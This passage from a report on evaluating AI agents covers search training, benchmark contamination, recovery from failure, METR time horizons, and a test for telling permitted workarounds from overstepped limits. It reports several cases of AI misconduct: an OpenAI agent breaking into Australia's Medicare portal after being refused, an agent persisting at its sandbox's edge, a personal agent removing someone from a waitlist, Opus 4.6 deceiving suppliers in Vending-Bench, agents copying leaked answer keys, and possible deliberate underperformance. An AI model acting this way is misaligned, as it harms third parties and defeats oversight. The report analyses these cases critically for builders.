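Training makes the choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives the correct attempt an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Because the reward covers the whole attempt, the model can learn habits that are hard to judge one step at a time, such as when to abandon a site, but a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful search.

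*CAFE* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at each of these stages on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the test in which agents search a fixed collection of documents. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 4.4% before training to 5.3% after fine-tuning and 6.8% after GRPO. Even with CAFE's own method, which adds learned feedback on whole trajectories, it reached only 7.7%.

The underlying model seems to matter more. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave several models the same simple search tool. Search-R1, a 32-billion-parameter model trained for search, answered 3.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4.1 and 55.9% for GPT-5.

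Training a model for search can also improve its answers when search is off. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Tongyi DeepResearch, a search agent that Alibaba trained from Qwen3-30B-A3B, on six sets of medical questions. These included 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard questions written by experts. (This Wang is not one of the Wangs behind Agent Workflow Memory and Anti-Persistence.)

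| Test | Original model | Search-trained, search off | Search-trained, search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 83.6% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| MedMCQA | 70.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical | 89.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedXpertQA | 21.8% | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| HLE, medical | 12.8% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 67.5% | 73.2% | 76.2% |

Training added 2 to 7 points with search turned off, and turning search on added another 2 to 15. The table doesn't include a run of the original model with search, so it can't show whether training made the agent better at searching or only better at answering.

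### How much the model already knew

*LiveBrowseComp* tested whether BrowseComp measures searching by comparing models' scores with and without tools. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly without any tools and 73.0% with them. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 20.4% to 69.8%. These figures count a question as correct if any of four attempts was right, so single-attempt scores would be lower.

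The study attributes the results without tools to broad knowledge, but that may be only part of the explanation. MiniMax M2.5 is the smallest of the open models tested, with 230 billion parameters, yet without tools it answered nearly twice as many BrowseComp-Plus questions as the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6. BrowseComp has been public since 2025, so models may have seen similar questions in training, and a score without tools doesn't distinguish that from broad knowledge.

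In another test, the researchers left the search tool on but removed every document that supported the right answer. The average score of six models fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it. MiniMax M2.5 dropped from 44.5% to 8.0%. The study concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses and do badly when nothing confirms them. Some of the drop could also come from agents declining to give answers they couldn't support. The travel office would welcome that from its agent, since saying it couldn't find a timetable does less harm than guessing one.

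The researchers then built a test, also called LiveBrowseComp, that models shouldn't be able to answer from memory. Each of its 335 questions depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the test was built, such as one about an earthquake, a sports match or a software flaw. Every model scored below 2% without tools. People who tried questions from both tests solved 30% of those from BrowseComp and 31% of those from LiveBrowseComp, so the answers to the new questions don't seem harder to find.

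| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |

The drops range from 14 to 36 points across all 11 models, although the abstract gives them as 25 to 40. The abstract also states that rankings on older tests no longer reliably predict performance, but BrowseComp rankings still predict LiveBrowseComp rankings fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The correlation between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart is higher, at 0.87, though with 11 models, chance could explain much of that difference. The drops are large enough to matter to a builder. The timetable agent looks for recent facts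 about small companies, so LiveBrowseComp is probably a better guide to how well it will search. That advantage will fade as newer models learn the facts behind the questions, unless the researchers keep replacing the questions.

### A fair test of search

The basic test is to run the same model on the same questions with search on and off, changing nothing else. The gain from search is the difference between the two scores, calculated the same way as the gain from memory. In R&D World's table, GPT-5.5's score on HLE rises from 41.4% without tools to 52.2% with them, and Claude Mythos 5's rises from 59.0% to 64.5%. But "tools" can include running code as well as searching, so these figures don't measure search alone.

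The runs with and without search should also have the same token limit and number of attempts, because an agent that reads pages processes far more text than one that answers at once and has more opportunities to notice a mistake. The run without search can use its tokens for longer reasoning. A limit on steps matters mainly when comparing search agents with each other, because a model without tools has little use for 250 steps.

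The search engine also has to stay the same. Chen and colleagues tested each model with BM25, which matches the words in a query, and with an embedding model, which matches meanings. Switching from BM25 to the embedding model raised accuracy from 14.6% to 35.4% for GPT-4.1, from 15.5% to 36.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 55.9% to 70.1% for GPT-5, and all three made slightly fewer searches. If a builder changed the model and the engine together, either could explain the improvement.

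Saved pages keep the runs comparable, as they do in a test of notes. For BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 look for pages that supported each known answer. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking those pages. The team added misleading pages found by searching for parts of each question, which brought the collection to 100,195 documents. They kept only 830 of the original 1,266 questions, mostly because they couldn't retrieve or confirm the evidence for the others, so the remaining questions may be easier to research.

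A small collection built around the questions is also much tidier than the web. *CORE* (2026) instead used a collection of 553 million documents assembled independently of the test. A fixed collection is better for finding out which component helps, while a test on the live web shows whether the agent can cope with broken links and pages that contradict each other. The travel office could compare versions of its agent on saved pages, then try the best one on the live web.

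### When the agent finds the answer key

Benchmark questions and their answers are often online, so an agent with web search may find the answer key and copy from it. Part of any improvement in its score may therefore come from copying. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) checked the logs of three Perplexity search agents for copies of the tests on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. The agents had retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of GPQA questions. In one log, an agent discarded its own calculation in favour of the answer it had found.

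High accuracy on these questions could just mean that they were easy, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran them. Accuracy fell by about 15%. Since the leak affected only 3.4% of HLE, the overall score would fall by about half a point at most. Sonar Deep Research, one of the three agents, scored roughly three times as high on HLE with search as without it, so leaks from Hugging Face explain little of that gain.

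Other sites hold copies of the benchmarks too. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell but stayed well above those without search. This cutoff also removes newer pages that the agent could legitimately use, so the fall overstates the effect of leaks from newer pages. The filter may also miss pages with no recorded date.

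Wang and colleagues searched more widely, including on exam-preparation sites and forums, and distinguished three kinds of leak: a search result that only points to a site connected with the benchmark, a page that contains the question without its answer, and a page that contains both. Only pages with both consistently helped the agent. On MedQA, its current answer was right in 8% of cases when it found the leaked answer and in 90% one turn later.

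The next table uses their counts for each group of questions to calculate Tongyi DeepResearch's score without the questions that had a leaked answer.

| Test | Questions with a leaked answer | Score on all questions | Score without the leaked ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24.3% | 87.3% | 84.7% |
| MMLU, medical | 7.7% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Medbullets | 3.0% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| MedQA | 2.7% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
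| HLE, medical | 2.0% | 24.8% | 23.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9% | 40.6% | 40.3% |

Wang and colleagues report that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, a figure they give for the HLE questions. It appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all the questions, 24.8%, and its score on those where no search result pointed to a benchmark-related site, 20.8%. But the agent found leaked answers to only three of the 149 questions, which can account for at most two of those four points. The largest effect in the table is on MedMCQA, where excluding leaked questions removes between two and three of the 15 points that search had added.

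Leaks can be common and still have little effect on the score. Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it got 99 right with search and 97 without, so the leaks can't have added much. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) measured only how common leaks were. For 13.8% of 513 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, a web search returned excerpts that contained the right answer and much of the question's wording.

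Filtering has changed the published BrowseComp scores very little. In a revised report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes 11 questions that its multi-agent system had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the questions, the system still solved eight of them, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the single-agent run, Anthropic marked three newly discovered cases as wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Rerunning the questions is fairer, because an agent that copied an answer might have found it properly without the leak.

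All these estimates depend on finding the leaks. Wang and colleagues used a language model to detect leaked answers, and on Medbullets it caught 83% of the leaks that people found. *Agent2World* (2025) checked whether its agent's search logs shared any run of ten words or symbols with the correct solutions, and found none in 50 tasks, but this check would miss a reworded copy. Builders can avoid most of the problem by testing on private questions, as long as nobody posts them online.

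### Testing search and notes together

Search and notes could complement each other. A note might record which query found an operator's timetable, or warn that one site often lists old dates. Search and notes could also overlap, since an agent that can search for a page has less need of a note with its address. To find out how they interact, a builder has to run the same agent with neither, with search only, with notes only and with both.

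For the timetable agent, "search off" could mean that it may open the operators' home pages, whose addresses it has, but may not query a search engine. Suppose it gets these numbers of timetables right out of 20:

| | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | 8 | 11 |
| With search | 12 | 14 |

Using both is better than using either alone. To see whether each makes the other more useful, the builder calculates the interaction:

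I = both − search only − notes only + neither = 14 − 12 − 11 + 8 = −1

Notes add three timetables without search but only two with it, so the benefits of notes and search overlap slightly here. If notes added more with search than without it, each would make the other more useful.

Measuring the interaction takes many runs because it combines the chance variation of four scores. Each score has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, as before, or about 2.2 timetables, which gives the interaction a standard deviation of about 4.5 timetables. The office would need to average about 20 runs of each condition to reduce that to 1 timetable. A builder who only wants to know whether to use both needs fewer runs.

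No published study appears to have run all four conditions with web search and notes that carry over from task to task. ReasoningBank's tests, for example, compared agents with and without notes but gave all of them access to the websites. *MemSearch-o1* (2026) compared a search agent with and without notes kept while answering a single question. The notes raised its score by 2 to 14 points on each of the eight question sets, for example from 54.6 to 67.8 on HotpotQA. This comparison covers two of the four conditions and doesn't show whether notes from one question help with the next.

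The closest match is *LabBook* (2026), which had DeepSeek V4 Flash improve programs over 30 rounds of experiments. The agent could keep a short set of notes, which it rewrote as it went, and could look up the full records of earlier experiments in its own log rather than on the web. The table shows its final scores on a geometry problem and a delivery-routing problem (higher is better).

| Condition | Geometry | Routing |
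|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.633 | 0.667 |
| Notes only | 0.633 | 0.667 |
| Retrieval only | 0.887 | 0.909 |
| Both | 0.945 | 0.994 |

Notes added nothing on their own, but they added 0.06 and 0.08 when the agent could also look up the records. *LabBook* suggests that notes work best when they direct the agent to exact evidence. The same could be true of notes that direct an agent to good web pages, but web pages change and are less reliable than an agent's log of its own experiments.

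In a four-way test with web search, leaks could end up in the notes. If the agent finds an answer key during one task and records its address, it can go straight there in every later task. The score with both search and notes would then rise, and the two would seem to complement each other even though the agent had only learned where to find the answers. The builder should check both the search logs and the notes file for leaked answers and their addresses.

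## Judging how agents recover from failure in long tasks

Even an agent with good notes and web search will fail at some steps, and a long task gives it more chances to fail. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, found that agents struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

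A simple model shows how much recovery matters. Suppose a task has n steps, each step goes wrong with probability e, and the agent recovers from a failure with probability r. If the failures are independent, the agent finishes the task with probability

P = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

An agent that makes an error on 2% of steps and never recovers finishes a 100-step task 13% of the time. With the same error rate, an agent that recovers from half of its errors finishes 37% of the time, and one that recovers from 90% of them finishes 82% of the time.

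### What recovery requires

Suppose that in November the timetable agent runs a script to save Valley Travel's timetable, and the script ends without an error but leaves an empty spreadsheet. The agent has to notice that the file is empty and find out that the site now shows times only after a visitor selects a route. It then has to try something different, such as selecting each route in turn. After 40 steps on one website, it also has to remember that it still needs to save other operators' timetables.

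An agent that manages each of these four things 90% of the time recovers from only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of its failures. In the model above, it would finish half of its 100-step tasks. Each breakdown leaves a different sign in the trajectory:

| Breakdown | Sign | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Failure not noticed | The agent reports success, but the file is empty or out of date | Test the file itself instead of relying on the report |
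| Wrong cause | The agent makes a repair and the same fault returns | Have the agent predict the result of its next action, then compare |
| No change of method | The agent repeats an action and gets the same result | Count repeated pairs of action and result |
| Goal lost | Operators drop out of the plan, or the run ends early | Compare the folder with the original list of operators |

Repeating failed actions has become less common as models have improved. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) sorted failed runs by cause. A version of GPT-4 from late 2023 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 failed runs, whereas o1, released about a year later, did so in 2 of 32. But o1 abandoned the task too early in 16 of its failed runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The failures came from different mixes of tasks, so these counts don't show that o1 gives up more often overall.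 Still, they suggest that a builder who watches only for repeated actions will miss many failures of newer agents.

It is still hard for agents to find a fault when its symptom appears far away from it. Playtech.ro's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* describes a test in which the news site VentureBeat planted five kinds of fault in a real program of about 8,400 lines. Four models had three attempts at each. All four fixed the simplest fault every time, but none fixed a case in which two faults hid each other. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 10 of its 15 attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 9. When VentureBeat raised the limit on tool calls from 70 to 100, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 10, a difference that could easily be chance.

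### Playing Pokémon with notes

The first Pokémon games take many hours, and players must beat eight "gym leaders" before the final battles. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet images of the screen, notes it could edit and a tool for pressing buttons. In February 2025 the company reported that the agent had beaten three gym leaders, while an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, had failed to leave the house where the game begins.

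On a public stream, the newer agent then got stuck in a cave. It had seen that players wake up at a healing centre when all their creatures faint, and it concluded that losing on purpose would take it to the town beyond the cave. But the game returns players to the last centre they visited. The agent had noticed that it was stuck and tried something new, but it misunderstood how the game worked.

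Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025 on a stream run by an independent developer. According to Google's technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models, the first full run took 813 hours and the second 406.5. The developer was still changing the harness during the first run, so the faster second run doesn't show that the agent learned from the first. Claude's and Gemini's progress isn't directly comparable because Gemini's harness supplied more help, including text taken from the game's memory.

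Google's report also describes how a false belief can enter an agent's goals and summaries and stay there for a long time. In Pokémon Blue, the player has to give certain guards a drink to get past them. In later remakes, the player instead needs an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini spent many hours looking for Tea. Trying different places only wasted more time, because the subgoal was impossible. For the second run, the developer told the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game.

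Google also found that once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. More recent agents need less help. GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

### Running a shop

Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs published in February 2025, tests whether an agent can keep pursuing a goal that has no natural end. The agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. A run can use more than 20 million tokens, but the model's context holds only the latest 30,000, so the agent has to use notes or a database to keep track of anything older.

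Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended its five runs with an average of $2,218 in money and stock, compared with $844 for a person who tried once. Its worst run ended at $476, less than it had started with. Every model misread a delivery date, forgot an order or drifted into an unrelated crisis in some runs, and few of those runs recovered. The breakdowns didn't cluster around the point where the context filled up, so a full context alone doesn't explain them.

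In one run, Claude tried to restock the machine before a delivery had arrived, a problem it could have solved by waiting a few hours. Instead, it took the missing goods as a sign that the business had failed and tried to close it. When the daily fee continued, Claude reported the charge to the FBI as a crime.

Vending-Bench 2, from November 2025, simulates a year and again starts the agent with $500. Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of $5,478, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018, partly by deceiving customers and suppliers. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000, so an agent that stays solvent for the year can still be running the business badly.

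In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025, and it lost money. It gave staff a 25% discount although nearly all its customers were staff. When an employee pointed this out, the agent agreed and said it would end the discounts. Within days it was offering them again, so a builder who checked only its reply would have wrongly counted this as a recovery.

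The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer Claude models, better tools for tracking stock and customers, and a second agent as manager. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic credited much of the progress to fixed procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. Because the models, tools and procedures changed together, we can't tell from the results how much each contributed.

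### Starting from a failed attempt

Most benchmarks begin in a clean environment, so they test recovery only if the agent happens to make a mistake. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) instead starts the agent partway through a failed attempt. Letta, which sells memory systems for agents, had a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, which are done by typing commands. Stronger models then took over the failed attempts, with the changed files and the earlier actions in place.

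The five stronger models averaged 26.3% on the original tasks but 11.2% in the recovery test. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first place to third. GPT-5 scored only 20.2% on the original tasks but came first at recovery. Letta concludes that recovering from failure is a separate ability from solving a task from scratch, though a ranking of five models is weak evidence.

Some of the fall in scores may come from how Letta chose the tasks, since tasks that a weak model fails are harder than average. But this probably doesn't explain all of it. If GPT-4o-mini had solved 10% of the original tasks and the stronger models had solved all of those too, the stronger models would still have averaged about 18% on the rest, well above 11.2%.

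Letta also varied what the new agent received. The agent did worse with only the damaged files than on a clean start, worse still with a summary of the earlier actions added, and worst with the full history. A Reflexion agent starts the task afresh, whereas these agents inherited both the damage and another model's unexplained mistakes, which may explain why the results appear to conflict with Reflexion's. Letta didn't test agents that had the failed history but a clean environment, so its results don't show how much harm the history does by itself.

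When a run by the timetable agent fails badly, it is safer to restore the folder to its last good state, keep the record of that run out of the context, and start again with a checked statement of what went wrong. These tests used models from 2025, so a builder should repeat the comparison with a current model.

### Learning inside an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into small turn-based games without telling it the rules or the aim, so the agent has to discover both by acting. People can solve all the games, and the score compares how many actions the agent needs with how many people needed. The score therefore measures how quickly an agent learns from its own failed moves within a game.

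ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model in two harnesses. Between steps, the Standard harness carries forward the visible notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction when the conversation grows long. The foundation tested six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

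| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two harnesses' best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. With both at the maximum setting, the gap is 36 points. Since the model is the same in both, a low score in the Standard harness doesn't prove that the model can't work out the games. The harness also made a larger difference than the reasoning setting. More reasoning may help in the Standard harness because the model has to reconstruct conclusions that its notes left out, but that wouldn't explain why "none" scored higher than "low".

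OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The agent could see a record of past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in a harness that favours its own models, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support its main point.

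TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still a large improvement.

The gap does show that Astra's own notes were a poor substitute for its full reasoning. Astra developed a compact shorthand for positions, rules and planned moves, but a note such as "turn left at the red block" can leave out when it applies, as the broad lesson about PDFs did.

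Notes may still be useful despite the gap, because ARC Prize reports no run in which Astra had none. A compacted history works much like notes, so part of the adapter's advantage may come from better summaries. Neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI gives separate scores for retained reasoning and compaction. The test also gives little evidence about whether notes from one game help in another, which is closer to what Continual Learning Bench measures.

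In another test, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with moving guards, it built a program that compared its predictions with what happened. The timetable agent could do the same on a small scale by writing down, before it saves a file, how many routes it expects the file to contain. An empty spreadsheet would then immediately contradict its prediction. Real websites are less predictable than these games, which have fixed rules that always produce the same result.

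### How METR measures long tasks

METR's time horizon measures an agent's ability by how long tasks take people. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, gives each task a length based on their successful times, and runs the agent six times on each. It then fits a curve to the agent's successes, which can be written as

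p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds at 94% of one-hour tasks and 80% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore only a quarter as long as its 50% horizon.

The first five values below come from METR (2026), which released a larger set of 228 tasks in January. All five predate a March correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%.

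| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

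Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. To set an upper limit on an agent's ability, METR needs tasks that the agent fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR calls any value above 16 hours unreliable with this set.

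*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published in November 2026. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did less well where success was a matter of judgement. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

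The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In January, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

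An agent that can't correct its mistakes will rarely finish a ten-hour task, so the time horizon partly reflects how well agents recover. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. But Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work, which includes that very few carry a heavy penalty for mistakes and none involves other autonomous agents. Mistakes in real work can be harder to undo. For example, a travel office that has already printed a wrong timetable can't fix it just by rerunning the script.

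Results from real work are lower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths predicted from a general capability index are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the difference comes from whose time is used to measure task length, because an expert who knows a project may finish a task up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR hires. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure himself. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for employees.

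METR's time horizon doesn't directly measure learning between tasks, since each run is independent. Notes might make an agent less like a newcomer and more like an experienced employee, but METR's method wouldn't measure that change.

### Lack of ability or lack of effort

An agent that stops too early may be unable to do the rest, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by testing a model's abilities one at a time, predicting how well it would do if it used them fully, and comparing that with its result on a combined task. In outline, the measure is

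goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (predicted − random)

where "random" is the score for acting at random. A value of 1 means that the model makes full use of what it can do.

The tasks involve stacking blocks. In one, the model estimates the blocks' heights from inexact measurements and can improve its estimates by measuring again. A model that can average several measurements but takes only one lacks effort in this sense. Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Prompts meant to motivate the models made only a moderate difference.

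The travel office can run a rough version of this test. Suppose that in short, separate trials the agent finds a moved timetable 90% of the time and copies a timetable correctly 90% of the time. If it used both abilities fully, it should get about 16.2 of the 20 operators right (0.9 × 0.9 × 20). If it gets 11, and acting at random would get none, its score is 11/16.2, or 68%.

Lack of effort is only one possible cause of that shortfall. The agent may have lost information it had in the short trials, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on ARC-AGI-3. Research that Arghal and colleagues cite suggests that models also sometimes underperform on purpose during evaluations. To narrow down the cause, the office can restart the agent from the point of failure several times in each of three ways: with its old context, with the same context plus an instruction to continue, and with a fresh context and an accurate summary.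 If only the fresh context helps, the harness is probably the cause. If the instruction alone is enough, the agent had stopped too early. If nothing helps, the agent may lack the ability, and a longer time limit would mostly add cost.

A longer limit or another attempt helps only with some tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, one attempt solves 50% of all the tasks and two attempts solve 58%, whereas two independent attempts would solve 75%. An agent that has failed twice in the same way therefore needs new information or help more than it needs a third try.

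The office should also decide in advance which stops count as failures. If an agent reports that a login page blocked it and moves on, the folder will be missing a timetable, but that doesn't show a lack of effort.

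## Telling a permitted workaround from an overstepped limit

The travel office needs a way to tell which workarounds the agent may try when something blocks it. Four questions help:

1. Was the block a fault or a refusal? A broken link is a fault, and the operator would want visitors to find the page anyway. A refusal is somebody's decision to keep visitors out or to limit what they do.
2. Would the person in charge approve if asked? The question has to describe the actual step. Almost anyone would say yes to "May I get the timetable another way?" but not to "May I use a password I found in another file?"
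3. Who else does it affect? The office can accept a risk to its own folder, but not on behalf of a bus operator or its passengers.
4. Can the agent undo it? It can delete a file it saved, but it can't take back a message that someone has read.

Only whoever made a refusal can lift it, so the office can't authorise the agent to get past an operator's login, however useful the timetable would be. Even when a block is a fault, the agent should consider other people's interests. If an operator's timetable page were broken, the agent might learn the departure times by reserving seats, but that could keep a passenger off the bus. An agent that can't tell whether a block is a fault or a refusal should treat it as a refusal and ask.

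The table applies the test to the moved page, the daily quota and the login.

| Workaround | Fault or refusal? | Would the office approve? | Who else does it affect? | Can the agent undo it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the page that moved | Fault | Yes | Nobody | Yes | Go ahead |
| Wait until the quota resets | Refusal, which the agent respects | Yes, if there is time | Nobody | Nothing to undo | Go ahead |
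| Pose as a second visitor | Refusal | No | The operator | Not the extra traffic | Stop |
| Log in with a password it found | Refusal | No | The operator and the account's owner | No, it has seen the pages | Stop and ask for an account |

An agent can fail the test even if its user benefits. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes a personal agent that removed another gym member from the waiting list for a popular class, which got its user a place. The user didn't know, and the agent couldn't restore the position that member had lost.

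### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on health care, a harmless request that led to the Australian break-in mentioned at the start of the report. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

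Researchers use the Medicare web portal to look up aggregate figures, and the OpenAI agent apparently started by doing the same. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent broke in after the portal blocked its access to certain information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

| Date in eastern Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters non-public parts of the portal |
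| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date, after a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, collects security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and reports the incident to the Australian Signals Directorate |
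| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of it |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement becomes public |

The report to the Signals Directorate comes from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The other entries come mainly from the released documents.

OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The agent also retrieved aggregate health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or credentials, deleted data, or kept its access. Albanese reported no sign of a wider breach, and Marles described the impact as relatively minor.

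OpenAI sent the notification by email 83 days after the breach. It took up to 54 days to find the incident among what it described as billions of evaluation and training runs, then at least 29 more to send the email. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese criticised the delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach. The government set up a taskforce, and the minister responsible asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected platform.

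The workaround fails every part of the test. The portal had refused the agent's request, OpenAI later said that its models "took actions we did not intend", and the system belonged to somebody else. Someone can delete the test file, but that won't undo the agent's reading. The agent could instead have answered from the public figures and listed what was missing.

Marles called the agent's contact with three other Australian websites, including the institute's, "entirely normal" because it had reached only public information there. Documents released later show that it had also tried to get non-public information from the institute's site. A supervisor should count such failed attempts as overstepping, because the agent had already shown that it would continue after a refusal, and only the site's defences stopped it.

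### A model that outlasted its limits

OpenAI had seen similar persistence internally. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. The model often kept trying when it reached the edge of its sandbox, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

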